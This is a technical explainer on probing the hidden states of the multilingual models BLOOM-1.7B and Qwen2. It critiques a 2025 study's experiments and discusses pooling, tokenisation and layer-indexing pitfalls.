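# How to probe BLOOM-1.7B and Qwen2 for meaning and grammar across languages

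## What probing is, and what kind of models BLOOM-1.7B and Qwen2 are

Probing is a method for finding out what information about language a model's internal vectors contain. A researcher runs text through a trained language model and saves the vector (a list of numbers) that the model computes for each piece of the text. The researcher then trains a small second model, the probe, to predict a linguistic property from those vectors alone, such as whether a noun is plural or which word is the subject of a verb. The language model is not changed while the probe trains. If the probe does well on examples it was not trained on, and controls rule out simpler explanations, the vectors contain information about the property.

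Probing a multilingual model can test whether it represents grammar and meaning similarly across languages. *How Does a Multilingual LM Handle Multiple Languages?* (Kakarla, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) examines this kind of question in two openly available models, BLOOM-1.7B and Qwen2. How much such a study can establish depends partly on how the models work and what text they were trained on.

### From text to hidden states

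Both models are decoder-only Transformers. In training, such a model has one task: given the beginning of a text, assign a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or even a single byte. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, the paper that introduced the BLOOM models, write the probability of a whole text as a product of these predictions. For a text of three tokens it is

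p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂).

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. BLOOM and Qwen2 both use byte-level byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges frequent adjacent pairs until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words usually end up as one token and rarer words as several. BLOOM's tokenizer averages 1.15 tokens per English word and 1.34 per Arabic word, which complicates comparisons between languages.

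Next, the model looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one vector per vocabulary item. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which mixes in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each position's vector separately. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at each position into a score for every vocabulary item, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

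Both models use causal attention, so each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. The hidden state of token t after layer l, written h(l, t), therefore depends only on h(l−1, 1) through h(l−1, t). For example, "The bank raised its rates" and "The bank was slippery with mud" begin with the same tokens, so the hidden state at "bank" is the same in both sentences at every layer. A probe given that vector could only guess which sense is meant, however well the model handles the full sentences. The information that distinguishes the two senses can appear only at later tokens. Encoder models such as BERT, an older and widely probed design, don't have this limitation because their attention runs in both directions.

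### What probes look for: morphology, syntax and semantics

Morphology concerns the form of words. English marks the plural at the end of a noun (*book*, *books*), while Swahili marks it at the beginning (*kitabu*, *vitabu*). Grammatical properties marked on the word itself are called morphosyntactic features. Common ones are number, case, tense and gender.

Syntax concerns how words combine into sentences. English puts the verb before its object, as in "Ram ate an apple", while Hindi puts it after, as in *Rām ne seb khāyā* (literally "Ram apple ate", with the marker *ne* after "Ram"). The verb and object have the same grammatical relation in both sentences, but because of causal attention, the vector for "apple" can contain information from "ate", while the vector for *seb* cannot contain information from *khāyā*. The relation therefore becomes available at different points in the two sentences,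 whether or not the model treats the two languages alike.

Semantics concerns meaning. English *bank* can mean a financial firm or the side of a river, and French *avocat* can mean a lawyer or an avocado. A semantic probe might predict which sense such a word has in a given passage. A related method, which has its own pitfalls, is to measure directly, without training a probe, whether a sentence and its translation get similar vectors.

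The most common tool for the grammatical questions is a linear probe, usually a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability: P(plural) = σ(w · h + b), where h is the hidden state, w the weights, b the constant and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. BLOOM-1.7B's hidden states have 2,048 dimensions, so a yes-or-no probe has 2,049 adjustable numbers, one weight per dimension plus the constant.

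Some authors use "probing" more loosely. Kakarla and colleagues describe it as giving a model designed tasks and analysing its outputs, which would also cover an ordinary benchmark. The narrower sense is worth keeping because it separates what the vectors contain from what the model does.

### Decodable and used

Researchers often say that a model "encodes" a property, which can mean two things. The weaker claim is that the property is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from the hidden states. The stronger claim is that the model uses this information, so removing or altering it inside the model changes the output in the expected way.

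Suppose a model has processed "The keys to the cabinet" and is about to predict the next word. A probe on the hidden state at "cabinet" correctly classifies the subject as plural, so the subject's number is decodable there. To show that the model uses this information, a researcher would have to change the hidden state to indicate a singular subject, run the remaining layers, and see whether "is" becomes more likely and "are" less likely. If the probabilities don't change, the probe may have found information that the model doesn't use to choose the verb.

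A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector in the embedding matrix, so a probe flexible enough to memorise the matrix could in principle recover any property determined by the token alone. For example, it could learn whether a token has an even number of letters, but this would be weak evidence that the model counts letters when it writes. A linear probe can also miss information that the model relies on, if the model stores it in a form that no flat boundary can separate.

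From their layer-by-layer analysis, Kakarla and colleagues conclude that "general semantics are encoded early in the model" and that deeper layers "play a critical role" in specific tasks. The first claim is most naturally read as being about what can be decoded from the model, and the second as being about what the model uses. Evidence that information can be decoded doesn't show that the model uses it.

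### BLOOM-1.7B

BLOOM was built by BigScience, an open research collaboration in which more than 1,200 people registered, using computing time on a French public supercomputer. The name refers both to the main model, which has 176 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and to a family of models in six sizes. BLOOM-1.7B, one of the small ones, has 24 layers, hidden states of 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of 250,680 items. The vocabulary is large because it covers many languages. At 2,048 numbers per item, the embedding matrix takes up about 513 million of the model's 1.72 billion parameters, or 30%.

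BLOOM-1.7B has 24 layers, and a probing study can use 25 sets of hidden states from it. Hugging Face's library, which most such studies rely on, can return them all. Hugging Face describes its bare BLOOM model as outputting raw hidden states. According to the documentation quoted in *Hidden states embedding tensors*, a thread on the company's forum, there is one set for the output of the embeddings and one for the output of each layer. Set 0 is the result of the table lookup, before any attention. BLOOM handles word order inside the attention step, by weakening the link between tokens that are far apart, and adds nothing about position to the embeddings. A given token therefore has the same vector in set 0 wherever it occurs, so anything a probe finds there is about the vocabulary and not the context.

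BLOOM's training corpus, ROOTS, contains 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages (counting Simplified and Traditional Chinese as two) and 13 programming languages. BLOOM-1.7B trained on about 341 billion tokens of it. Le Scao and colleagues published the size of each language's share in bytes, made 223 of the corpus's 498 component datasets directly available, and invited researchers to apply for access to the rest. Such openness is rare, and it is the best reason to probe BLOOM, because it lets researchers compare a probe's score in a language such as Tamil or Yoruba with the amount of that language in the training data.

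### Qwen2

Qwen2 is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, so a result about Qwen2 should specify the model's size. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes four dense models, which use every parameter for every token, and one mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The mixture-of-experts model has 57 billion parameters, with 14 billion active for each token. The table lists each model's depth and width alongside those of BLOOM-1.7B.

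| Model | Layers | Sets of hidden states | Dimensions | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-1.7B | 24 | 25 | 2,048 | 341 billion |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 24 | 25 | 896 | 12 trillion |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 28 | 29 | 1,536 | 7 trillion |
| Qwen2-7B | 28 | 29 | 3,584 | 7 trillion |
| Qwen2-72B | 80 | 81 | 8,192 | 7 trillion |
| Qwen2-57B-A14B | 28 | 29 | 3,584 | 4.5 trillion on top of Qwen2-7B's |

All Qwen2 sizes share a tokenizer with 151,643 regular tokens and 3 control tokens. Alibaba released base models, which are only pre-trained, and instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests. Yang and colleagues mixed instruction data into pre-training and used earlier Qwen models to synthesise part of the corpus, so even the base models were not trained only on text written by people.

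Qwen2-1.5B is the closest Qwen2 model to BLOOM-1.7B in size, but it was trained on roughly twenty times as many tokens. The two also differ in tokenizer, choice of languages, depth, width and layer design. If one scores higher on a probe, we can't tell from the gap alone which of these differences is responsible. A conclusion about architecture would require much more than a comparison of these two models.

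The Qwen2 technical report says that the data supports "approximately 30 languages" and names eleven: English, Chinese, Spanish, French, German, Arabic, Russian, Korean, Japanese, Thai and Vietnamese. The Qwen team's site lists 27 languages in addition to English and Chinese, including Hindi, Bengali and Urdu but not Tamil or Swahili. The report doesn't give the amount of pre-training data for any single language, so nobody outside Alibaba can look up how much of each language Qwen2 was trained on, as the ROOTS table allows for BLOOM.

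### Why researchers still probe older models

Both models are now well behind the state of the art. The Qwen line has since gone through several generations and is now at Qwen4. Digital Watch's *Qwen3.5 debuts with hybrid architecture and expanded multimodal capabilities* reports that coverage grew from 119 to 201 languages and dialects in one step. The current flagship, Qwen4-Max, appeared on 16 November 2026 with 2.4 trillion parameters. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba has kept the weights closed. Outsiders can send the model text and read its answers, but they can't probe it because they have no access to its hidden states.

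The smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B is open and has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). It combines two kinds of attention that save memory on long texts, has additional embeddings for short sequences of tokens, and accepts images and video. Probing should still be possible in principle, since layers of this kind also produce a vector per token. But the model is not simply a token lookup followed by a uniform stack of layers, so a probing result would be harder to trace to a cause.

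BLOOM-1.7B is much easier to work with. Its training data is documented, and at two bytes per parameter its weights take up about 3.4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary graphics card. Researchers are still studying the BLOOM family. *LinguaMap* (2026), for example, examines the 7.1-billion-parameter version layer by layer in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and French. But few people now have a practical reason to use these models, and someone would have to test whether findings about them hold for a system like Qwen4.

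### "Low-resource" depends on the model

For probing, the relevant measure of a language's resources is how much of it was in the model's training data. Studies of multilingual models usually divide languages into high-resource and low-resource, but they often base these labels on a general impression of how much text or software exists for a language worldwide. The next table gives each language's share of BLOOM's whole training corpus (code included) and shows which of these languages Alibaba names for Qwen2.

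| Language | Size in ROOTS (GB) | Share of ROOTS | On the Qwen team's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 485 | 30% | yes |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 261 | 16% | yes (as "Chinese") |
| French | 208 | 13% | yes |
| Spanish | 175 | 11% | yes |
| Arabic | 74.9 | 4.6% | yes |
| Hindi | 24.6 | 1.5% | yes |
| Tamil | 8.0 | 0.5% | no |
| Swahili | 0.24 | 0.015% | no |
| German | not listed | – | yes |

Kakarla and colleagues call Arabic, Tamil and Swahili low-resource. For BLOOM, the label fits Swahili well but Arabic badly, because Arabic is the sixth largest natural language in ROOTS, with more than 300 times as much data as Swahili. Measuring in bytes exaggerates the difference, since the standard encoding uses two bytes for an Arabic letter and one for most Swahili letters, but even half the Arabic figure is over 150 times the Swahili one. Tamil ranks twelfth, between the two. The number of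 people who speak a language is also a poor guide to how much data it has in ROOTS. Hindi has only about 40% more than Catalan, though it has far more speakers.

German is a high-resource language and is on the Qwen team's list, but the builders of ROOTS did not include it. Some German probably got in through web pages labeled as other languages, but for BLOOM it is still closer to an unseen language than to a well-supported one. A study of BLOOM that groups German with French and Spanish is therefore mixing a poorly supported language with two well-supported ones.

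The division is harder to draw for Qwen2. Its training data may have included Tamil or Swahili even though they aren't on the list, and we can't tell from the list whether the data had a tenth as much Hindi as English or a hundredth. A claim that Qwen2 does well "for a low-resource language" therefore rests on a guess about its training data.

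## The 2025 study of BLOOM-1.7B and Qwen2: what it did and what it reported

Kakarla and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, they compared the vectors of single words with those of their translations. In the second, they did the same for whole sentences at each layer. In the third, they fine-tuned two models on a task in English and tested them in Arabic and Swahili. Unlike probing, fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, because it continues the model's training on labelled examples of one task. The experiments differ in their texts, languages and models.

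| Experiment | Material | Languages besides English | Models | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 5,000 words | French, German, Spanish, Chinese | not clearly stated | cosine similarity |
| Sentences | translated sentences | Arabic, Hindi, Tamil | BLOOM-1.7B and Qwen2 (size not given) | cosine similarity at each layer |
| Transfer | pairs of sentences | Arabic, Swahili | BLOOM-560m and multilingual BERT | accuracy on the task |

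### Words and their translations

Kakarla and colleagues took the 5,000 English words from the Gutenberg dataset and translated them with Google's Cloud Translation service. They used a pre-trained model to turn each word into a vector, then measured the cosine similarity between each English word and its translation. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers also plotted the words, using PCA and t-SNE to reduce the vectors to a few dimensions.

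French, German and Spanish scored high, and Chinese scored much lower. The authors give these scores only as a plot, without averages. In the t-SNE plot, the three European languages overlap with English, while Chinese forms a separate cluster. The authors attribute the pattern to shared roots and similar grammar.

Shared spelling could explain part of this result. The word "animal" is the same in English, French and Spanish, so the tokenizer produces the same tokens and the model computes the same vectors. The cosine is then exactly 1, whatever the model has learned about animals. This can't happen with a word written in Chinese characters. Kakarla and colleagues don't mention removing identically spelled words. The translation service also received single words without context, so nothing indicated which sense of "bank" to translate into French.

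It's also unclear which model produced the vectors. The introduction to this experiment mentions BLOOM-1.7B as an example of a multilingual model, but the method refers only to "pre-trained transformer-based language models". This matters most for German, which scored high even though it was left out of ROOTS, BLOOM's training corpus. Chinese, the second largest language in ROOTS, scored low. If the vectors came from BLOOM-1.7B, the amount of training text can't explain the ranking. If they came from another model, the result isn't evidence about BLOOM.

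Niranjan, Ramakanth Kumar and colleagues did identify the models they tested in a follow-up study, *Cross-lingual semantic alignment and transfer learning using multilingual language models* (2026). They used 3,000 English words and their translations into French, Hindi and Kannada, a language of southern India. In BLOOM-1.7B, the average cosine with English was 0.95 for French, −0.14 for Hindi and −0.18 for Kannada. The split is again between languages written in the Latin alphabet and languages written in other scripts. This fits the spelling explanation but doesn't prove it, because French is also closer to English in other ways and has over eight times as much text in ROOTS as Hindi.

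### Sentences, layer by layer

For the second experiment, Kakarla and colleagues took English sentences and their Arabic, Hindi and Tamil translations from OPUS, a public collection of translated texts. They extracted hidden states from every layer of BLOOM-1.7B and Qwen2 and measured the cosine between each English sentence and its translation. Their approximate results were:

| Model and language | First layers | Layers 5–15 | Last layers |
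|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, Hindi | 0.92–0.95 | 0.75–0.80 | 0.68 |
| BLOOM, Tamil | 0.92–0.95 | 0.75–0.80 | 0.60 |
| BLOOM, Arabic | 0.50 | peak of 0.60 at layer 5 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2, Hindi and Tamil | 0.95 | 0.80–0.85 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Qwen2, Arabic | 0.45, rising quickly to 0.80 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.80 |

In both models, Hindi and Tamil start much closer to English than Arabic does. Their similarity to English falls through BLOOM's layers, while in Qwen2 it dips and then mostly recovers. Arabic's similarity to English ends about where it began in BLOOM but rises by 0.35 in Qwen2.

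The authors also plotted the average value in BLOOM's hidden states. It stays near zero up to layer 5, settles at 0.05 to 0.10 in the middle layers, and drops to −1.0 at layer 25. They interpret the drop as "severe degradation of useful representations". An average can't show such degradation, because every number in a vector can shift by the same amount without any loss of information.

The falling cosines show that something changes in BLOOM's later layers, but the change may be useful to the model. *LinguaMap* reports a similar fall in the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM. Similarity between English and the other languages is 0.97 to 0.99 in the middle layers, then drops in layers 24 to 30, to 0.36 for Arabic and 0.42 for Hindi. The paper interprets the drop as the point where the model starts to control which language it writes in. The last hidden state has to favour tokens in the language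 of the input sentence, so we should expect the vectors for Arabic and English sentences to move apart. This explanation has some independent support. When the researchers converted the hidden states of intermediate layers into word probabilities, the probability of words in the prompt's language recovered strongly after layer 20.

This doesn't answer the question for BLOOM-1.7B. The larger model has 30 layers, and its similarities rise in the early layers, whereas those for Hindi and Tamil in BLOOM-1.7B start high and decline. But a drop in similarity near the output doesn't by itself show that a model has lost information.

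The sentence scores are hard to interpret because several details are missing. Kakarla and colleagues don't report the number of sentence pairs, the pooling rule they used to combine token vectors into one vector per sentence, or which part of OPUS they used. OPUS includes both film subtitles and translations of the Quran, so if the Arabic and Hindi pairs came from different kinds of text, that could explain some of the gap between the languages.

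These choices could have large effects. In BLOOM-1.7B, Niranjan and colleagues found a cosine of −0.14 between English and Hindi words, while Kakarla and colleagues found 0.92 to 0.95 between English and Hindi sentences in the first layers. Word and sentence scores needn't match, but the first result suggests no alignment and the second almost perfect alignment. Niranjan and colleagues don't state their layer or pooling rule either, so we can't tell what caused the difference.

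### Inference in Arabic and Swahili

The third experiment used XNLI, a test of natural language inference. A model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "You don't have to stay there" entails "You can leave". To build XNLI, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) collected 7,500 English examples for development and testing, hired translators to put them into 14 other languages, and copied the English labels to the translations. The training examples come from MultiNLI, an older English dataset.

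Kakarla and colleagues fine-tuned BLOOM-560m and multilingual BERT on the English training data, cutting or padding each input to 128 tokens. They then tested both models on the validation examples in English, Arabic and Swahili. Fine-tuning on a task in one language and testing on it in another is called zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. They reported accuracy and F1, which combines precision (the share of examples given a certain label that actually have it) and recall (the share of examples with that label that the model labels correctly).

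| Model | Measure | English | Arabic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560m | accuracy | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| BLOOM-560m | F1 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Multilingual BERT | accuracy | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Multilingual BERT | F1 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

BLOOM-560m's F1 in Arabic is 0.10 below its accuracy. XNLI's three labels are about equally common, because its writers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every premise. The authors don't specify whether the F1 scores are averages over the three labels. If they are, the gap suggests that the model handled at least one label badly. The same applies to BERT in Swahili.

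BERT's scores are suspiciously low. Its 54% accuracy in English is barely better than the 53% that Conneau and colleagues cite for a classifier that sees only one of the two sentences, and so can't judge the relation between them. Their own 2018 system, which used an LSTM, an older kind of network, reached 73.7% in English, 64.8% in Arabic and 55.7% in Swahili on the test examples. They had used translated sentences to align Arabic and Swahili with English, which gave the system extra help in those two languages but doesn't explain the gap in English. The most likely explanation is that something went wrong in fine-tuning BERT, or that the fine-tuning stopped too early.

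BLOOM-560m may have been undertrained too. Niranjan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on English XNLI data and got 72.3% on the French test set, which is higher than Kakarla and colleagues got in English, their training language. If both models were poorly fine-tuned, comparing them gives only weak evidence about which one transfers better.

### What the authors conclude

Kakarla and colleagues conclude that word vectors from Transformers capture relationships between languages. They also conclude that Qwen2 aligns languages better than BLOOM and more stably across layers, "particularly for low-resource languages like Arabic". They attribute BLOOM's decline in the deeper layers to its architecture. From the transfer experiment, they conclude that BLOOM-560m consistently beats multilingual BERT but that both models remain weak in low-resource languages.

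Some of this matches the reported numbers. In the last layers, all three languages are closer to English in Qwen2 than in BLOOM, and BLOOM-560m has higher accuracy in every language tested. The authors also recommend extending the word analysis to more languages and to words in context, and adding tasks such as syntactic parsing.

The claims about architecture are much weaker, because BLOOM-1.7B and Qwen2 also differ in many other ways. The recommendations based on them, such as different learning rates for different layers and "advanced attention mechanisms", are untested.

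### Experiments without results

The authors announce a second task for BLOOM-1.7B and Qwen2, named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text). They planned to score each layer by F1 but report no scores, so readers can't check their claim that layers near the output "exhibited heightened sensitivity to named entities". This claim is the main support for the broader conclusion that deeper layers specialise in particular tasks.

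Kakarla and colleagues chose CoNLL-2003 to evaluate high-resource and low-resource languages, but the dataset couldn't have tested the languages in question. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, by Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, describes data only in English and German, taken from newspaper or news-agency text of the 1990s. The dataset has no Arabic, Hindi or Tamil, and Kakarla and colleagues don't mention translating it.

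Kakarla and colleagues don't describe training a probe on the models' hidden states, so the study reports no probing in the narrow sense. It measures similarities, plots averages and tests fine-tuned models, none of which shows whether a property such as number or tense is decodable from the hidden states of BLOOM-1.7B or Qwen2. CoNLL-2003 would have suited an ordinary probing experiment in English. Its annotators labelled every word as part of a person, organisation, location or other name, or as outside any name, and the English training set has almost 15,000 sentences. A researcher could train a linear probe on each layer's hidden states and report its F1 on the test set.

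The abstract also lists sentiment analysis among the transfer tasks, but the only transfer results are for inference.

### Which Qwen2?

The paper doesn't give the size of its Qwen2 model, but its layer numbers suggest Qwen2-0.5B. It describes the deeper layers of both models as layers 15 to 25. Only Qwen2-0.5B fits a range that ends at 25, because it has 25 sets of hidden states and every other size has at least 29.

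If that is the right model, Qwen2 scored better despite being less than a third the size of BLOOM-1.7B. But it was trained on about 35 times as many tokens, so the result would still be weak evidence about architecture.

The authors may instead have used a larger Qwen2 and plotted only its first 25 sets of hidden states. That would undermine their comparison, because BLOOM's similarities fall towards the output and the plot would omit the later Qwen2 layers, where a similar fall might appear. It seems more likely that they used the smallest model, but only their code or a correction could settle it.

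### Transfer efficiency, recomputed

The transfer experiment didn't include BLOOM-1.7B or Qwen2, the models used in the sentence experiment, so it didn't measure how well either one transfers. Niranjan and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. After they fine-tuned BLOOM-1.7B on English data, it reached 75.5% in French and 61.5% in Kannada, two to three points above BLOOM-560m in each language.

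Kakarla and colleagues also compared their two models by transfer efficiency, the accuracy in a language divided by the accuracy in English. They report 0.87 for Arabic and 0.73 for Swahili in BLOOM-560m, against 0.84 and 0.71 in BERT, and conclude that BLOOM-560m retains more of what it learned in English. Their own accuracies give the opposite result:

| Model | Arabic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
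| BLOOM-560m | 0.59 / 0.70 = 0.84 | 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.47 / 0.54 = 0.87 | 0.40 / 0.54 = 0.74 |

The paper seems to attach each pair of figures to the wrong model. The remaining difference, 0.73 versus 0.74, is small enough to come from rounding. By this measure, BERT transfers more efficiently in both languages.

But it would be wrong to conclude that BERT is better at transfer, because the measure rewards models that do badly in English. With three equally common labels, a model that guesses at random gets about a third of the answers right in every language, so its transfer efficiency is a perfect 1. A fairer version subtracts chance from both accuracies before dividing:

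(accuracy in the target language − 1/3) / (accuracy in English − 1/3).

This gives BLOOM-560m 0.70 for Arabic and 0.45 for Swahili, against 0.66 and 0.32 for BERT. BLOOM-560m is ahead again, but rounding in the published accuracies could account for its lead in Arabic, though not in Swahili. The paper's conclusion may therefore be right for Swahili, but the figures it cites as support are the other model's, and BERT's poor fine-tuning makes any ranking doubtful.

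### The "low-resource" labels

Kakarla and colleagues attribute several results to a lack of training data, but this doesn't explain BLOOM's result for Arabic in the sentence experiment. According to the sizes Le Scao and colleagues published, BLOOM's training corpus, ROOTS, contains three times as much Arabic text as Hindi and nine times as much as Tamil. Yet Arabic has the lowest similarity to English at every stage reported. The cause must be something other than a shortage of Arabic text, such as the choice of sentences, the tokenizer or the similarity measure.

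Qwen2's results raise a similar problem, because Tamil sentences end up closer to English (cosines of 0.85 to 0.90) than Arabic ones do (0.80), even though Qwen's published list of training languages includes Arabic but not Tamil. Qwen2 may have been trained on some Tamil anyway. The cosines may also be a poor measure of how well the model has learned a language, since unrelated sentences can have high cosines too.

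The label fits the transfer experiment better. Swahili has far less text in ROOTS than Arabic, and BLOOM-560m is less accurate in Swahili, as we would expect if having less training data lowers accuracy. But the experiment covers only two languages besides English, so it can't separate the effect of training data from other differences between Arabic and Swahili.

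## Extracting hidden states: texts, tokens, pooling and layers

A researcher chooses texts, tokenises them, runs the frozen model on them, stores the hidden states of each layer, and pools these into one vector per word or sentence for the probe. The choice made at any step can change the result, which may explain why two studies of BLOOM-1.7B found such different cosine similarities between English and Hindi.

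### Choosing texts

A parallel corpus contains the same sentences in several languages, so a difference between languages can't come from one of them having harder topics. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026) uses FLORES+, a set of sentences that people translated into many languages, and compares each language with English layer by layer. But most parallel corpora have no grammatical labels to probe for. Translators also tend to follow the wording of the original, so their sentences may be less typical of the language than what its speakers write themselves.

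Machine translation is cheap and covers many more languages, but it adds errors, probably more in languages with little data. In *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used Google Translate to put 1,496 English statements about cities and 1,000 hotel opinions into 15 languages. They trained probes to tell true statements about cities from false ones. In Qwen-7B, an older Qwen model, the probe was right 98% of the time in French and 45% in Oriya, an Indian language. The model may well represent Oriya badly, but the score would also fall if the translation garbled city names, because the labels would no longer fit the sentences. Li and colleagues acknowledge that translation may add noise. A study like this should have speakers check a sample in each language and report the error rates.

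For grammar, the usual choice is Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts in many languages annotated with one shared scheme. Most of the texts were not translated for the purpose, and the labels apply to individual words. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (Wang, Minervini and Ponti, 2024) used it to probe three sizes of BLOOM in 13 languages. *Universal and Independent* (Serikov, Protasov and colleagues, 2022) started with 289 repositories in 172 languages but could use only 194 of them, in 104 languages. Of the rest, 71 had no annotation files, and 16, including one for Hindi and two for Chinese, had no morphological annotation. The texts also differ in topic, length and quantity, so a lower score in Arabic than in Hindi may reflect the texts rather than the model.

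Universal Dependencies is better for questions about number or tense, and human translations are better for asking whether a model represents the same meaning similarly in two languages.

### Tokenising and running the model

BLOOM's tokenizer encodes a word differently depending on whether a space comes before it, but annotated corpora usually store sentences as lists of words without the spaces. Hugging Face provides a setting that adds the missing space, but warns that performance may suffer because BLOOM was not pre-trained that way. It's safer to tokenise the sentence as originally written and use character positions to match tokens to words. Some words still won't match. For example, Universal Dependencies splits French *du* ("of the") into two words, *de* and *le*, and neither has its own token.

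The researcher then runs the model and saves the hidden states. BLOOM-1.7B produces 25 sets of 2,048 numbers for each token. At two bytes per number, that comes to about 100 kilobytes per token, or 10 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. Most researchers therefore pool before saving, so they have to run the model again to try another pooling rule.

Sentences in a batch must have equal length, so the software fills the shorter ones with padding tokens, which must not enter the pooled vector. In *modeling bloom*, the file that defines BLOOM in Hugging Face's library, the built-in sentence classifier finds the rightmost token that isn't padding. An older adaptation, Hugging Face's *modeling cc bloom*, counts the real tokens and subtracts one to get the position, counting from 0. That works only if the padding is on the right. If a six-token sentence has four padding tokens on its left, the older code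 picks position 5, which holds the sentence's second token instead of its last.

### One vector per sentence

Researchers who probe encoder models often represent a sentence by its first token, a special marker that can attend to the whole text. Serikov and colleagues did this with multilingual BERT. This method fails in a decoder-only model because, under causal attention, the first token's hidden state never depends on the words that follow. "The bank failed" and "The children are asleep" would have identical vectors at every layer because both begin with "The". If the researcher puts a start marker before each text, every sentence in every language gets the same vector, and all translations appear to match perfectly.

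Li and colleagues use the last token because it can attend to everything before it. But its hidden state also depends on which token comes last. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) describes prompts that end in a colon. BLOOM's tokenizer often merges the colon with the preceding word, as in English "is:" and Spanish "es:", but keeps it separate in Arabic, Catalan and French. The paper attributes lower similarity between languages to this mismatch, which is unrelated to meaning.

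A result by Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, may have a similar cause. They trained probes to identify which of five languages a sentence was in, using the final token's hidden state in six models. Average accuracy was 18–20% at layer 0, no better than guessing, and 93–100% at layer 1. They interpret the jump as an early reorganisation that separates the languages. A simpler explanation is that nearly every sentence ended with the same token. If so, no probe could tell the languages apart at layer 0, because that layer contains no context.

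The layer 0 scores for OpenMath2-8B fit this well. They were 0, 0, 20, 40 and 40% for the five languages, which is what we'd see if the probe assigned every sentence to a single language in each of five training runs. Padding could explain this, but a shared full stop can't, because Chinese has its own full stop, which a probe could recognise. This is an inference from the published scores, but anyone with the code could check it by printing the final tokens.

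Mean pooling averages over all T tokens of the sentence:

s(l) = (h(l, 1) + h(l, 2) + … + h(l, T)) / T.

*LinguaMap* averages the token vectors and argues that the mean captures the meaning of the whole sequence even when languages tokenise it very differently. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one token. But in a decoder-only model, most of the averaged vectors come from incomplete sentences. In a sentence of T tokens, a token can attend to only (T + 1)/2 tokens on average, about half the sentence, and information available only once the model has read the final word makes up a small part of the mean. A word split into five tokens also counts five times as much as a single-token word. At layer 0 of BLOOM, the mean does not depend on word order.

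The layer where languages are most alike may also depend on which tokens are measured. *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval* (2025) measures similarity to English separately for different parts of a prompt in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For the question's tokens, similarity is highest about a third of the way through the layers. For the last token of the prompt, similarity changes across layers in a different pattern.

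A reasonable default for representing a sentence is the mean of the hidden states over its non-padding tokens, with the last token's hidden state as a check. If the two methods rank the languages differently, the ranking isn't reliable.

### One vector per word

When the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the researcher also has to pool the pieces' hidden states into one vector. Wang and colleagues average them. Another option is to use only the last piece, because its hidden state is the only one that can depend on the whole word. Averaging includes vectors that the model computed before processing the rest of the word, but it keeps information about the early pieces that the last hidden state may not contain.

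The difference between using a word's last piece and averaging its pieces is clearest at layer 0, where each piece has only its own embedding. Suppose the tokenizer splits English *books* into *book* and *s*, and Swahili *vitabu* ("books") into *vi* and *tabu*. The last piece contains the English plural ending but not the Swahili plural prefix. A probe would therefore do better in English because of where the plural marker falls, regardless of what the model knows about Swahili. Averaging includes both pieces in both languages. After a few layers, attention can carry information from *vi* to *tabu*, so the last piece becomes a fairer choice. A study that compares languages from layer 0 upwards should therefore average, and can report last-piece results separately for later layers.

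### Which layer is layer 25?

Hugging Face's library stores BLOOM-1.7B's 25 sets of hidden states in a list numbered from 0, which the code in *modeling bloom* fills as follows:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 | token embeddings, after a normalisation step |
| 1 to 23 | outputs of layers 1 to 23 |
| 24 | output of layer 24, after the final normalisation |

The list is numbered from 0 to 24, so "layer 25" must mean the 25th entry, number 24. Wang and colleagues also count 25 layers, and their "layers 13 and 17" could be entries 13 and 17 or entries 12 and 16. An error of one layer matters at the ends of a model but rarely in the middle.

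The last entry differs from the others because the code applies the final normalisation before storing it. The library never returns the unnormalised output of layer 24, so a researcher who wants it has to attach a hook, a small function that copies a layer's output while the model runs.

BLOOM's final step is a LayerNorm. It takes the hidden state of one token, subtracts the mean m of its 2,048 numbers, and divides by their standard deviation s. It then multiplies each dimension j by a learned weight g and adds a learned constant b:

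y(j) = g(j) · (h(j) − m) / s + b(j).

Qwen2 also normalises the vector after its last layer, according to NVIDIA's description of the model. In Hugging Face's *SAIL-VL-2B / modeling_qwen2.py*, a copy of the Qwen2 code, this normalisation rescales the vector but doesn't subtract the mean or add a constant. Qwen2's last stored state is probably normalised too, since its code reuses parts of the Llama code, which has traditionally normalised the state before storing it.

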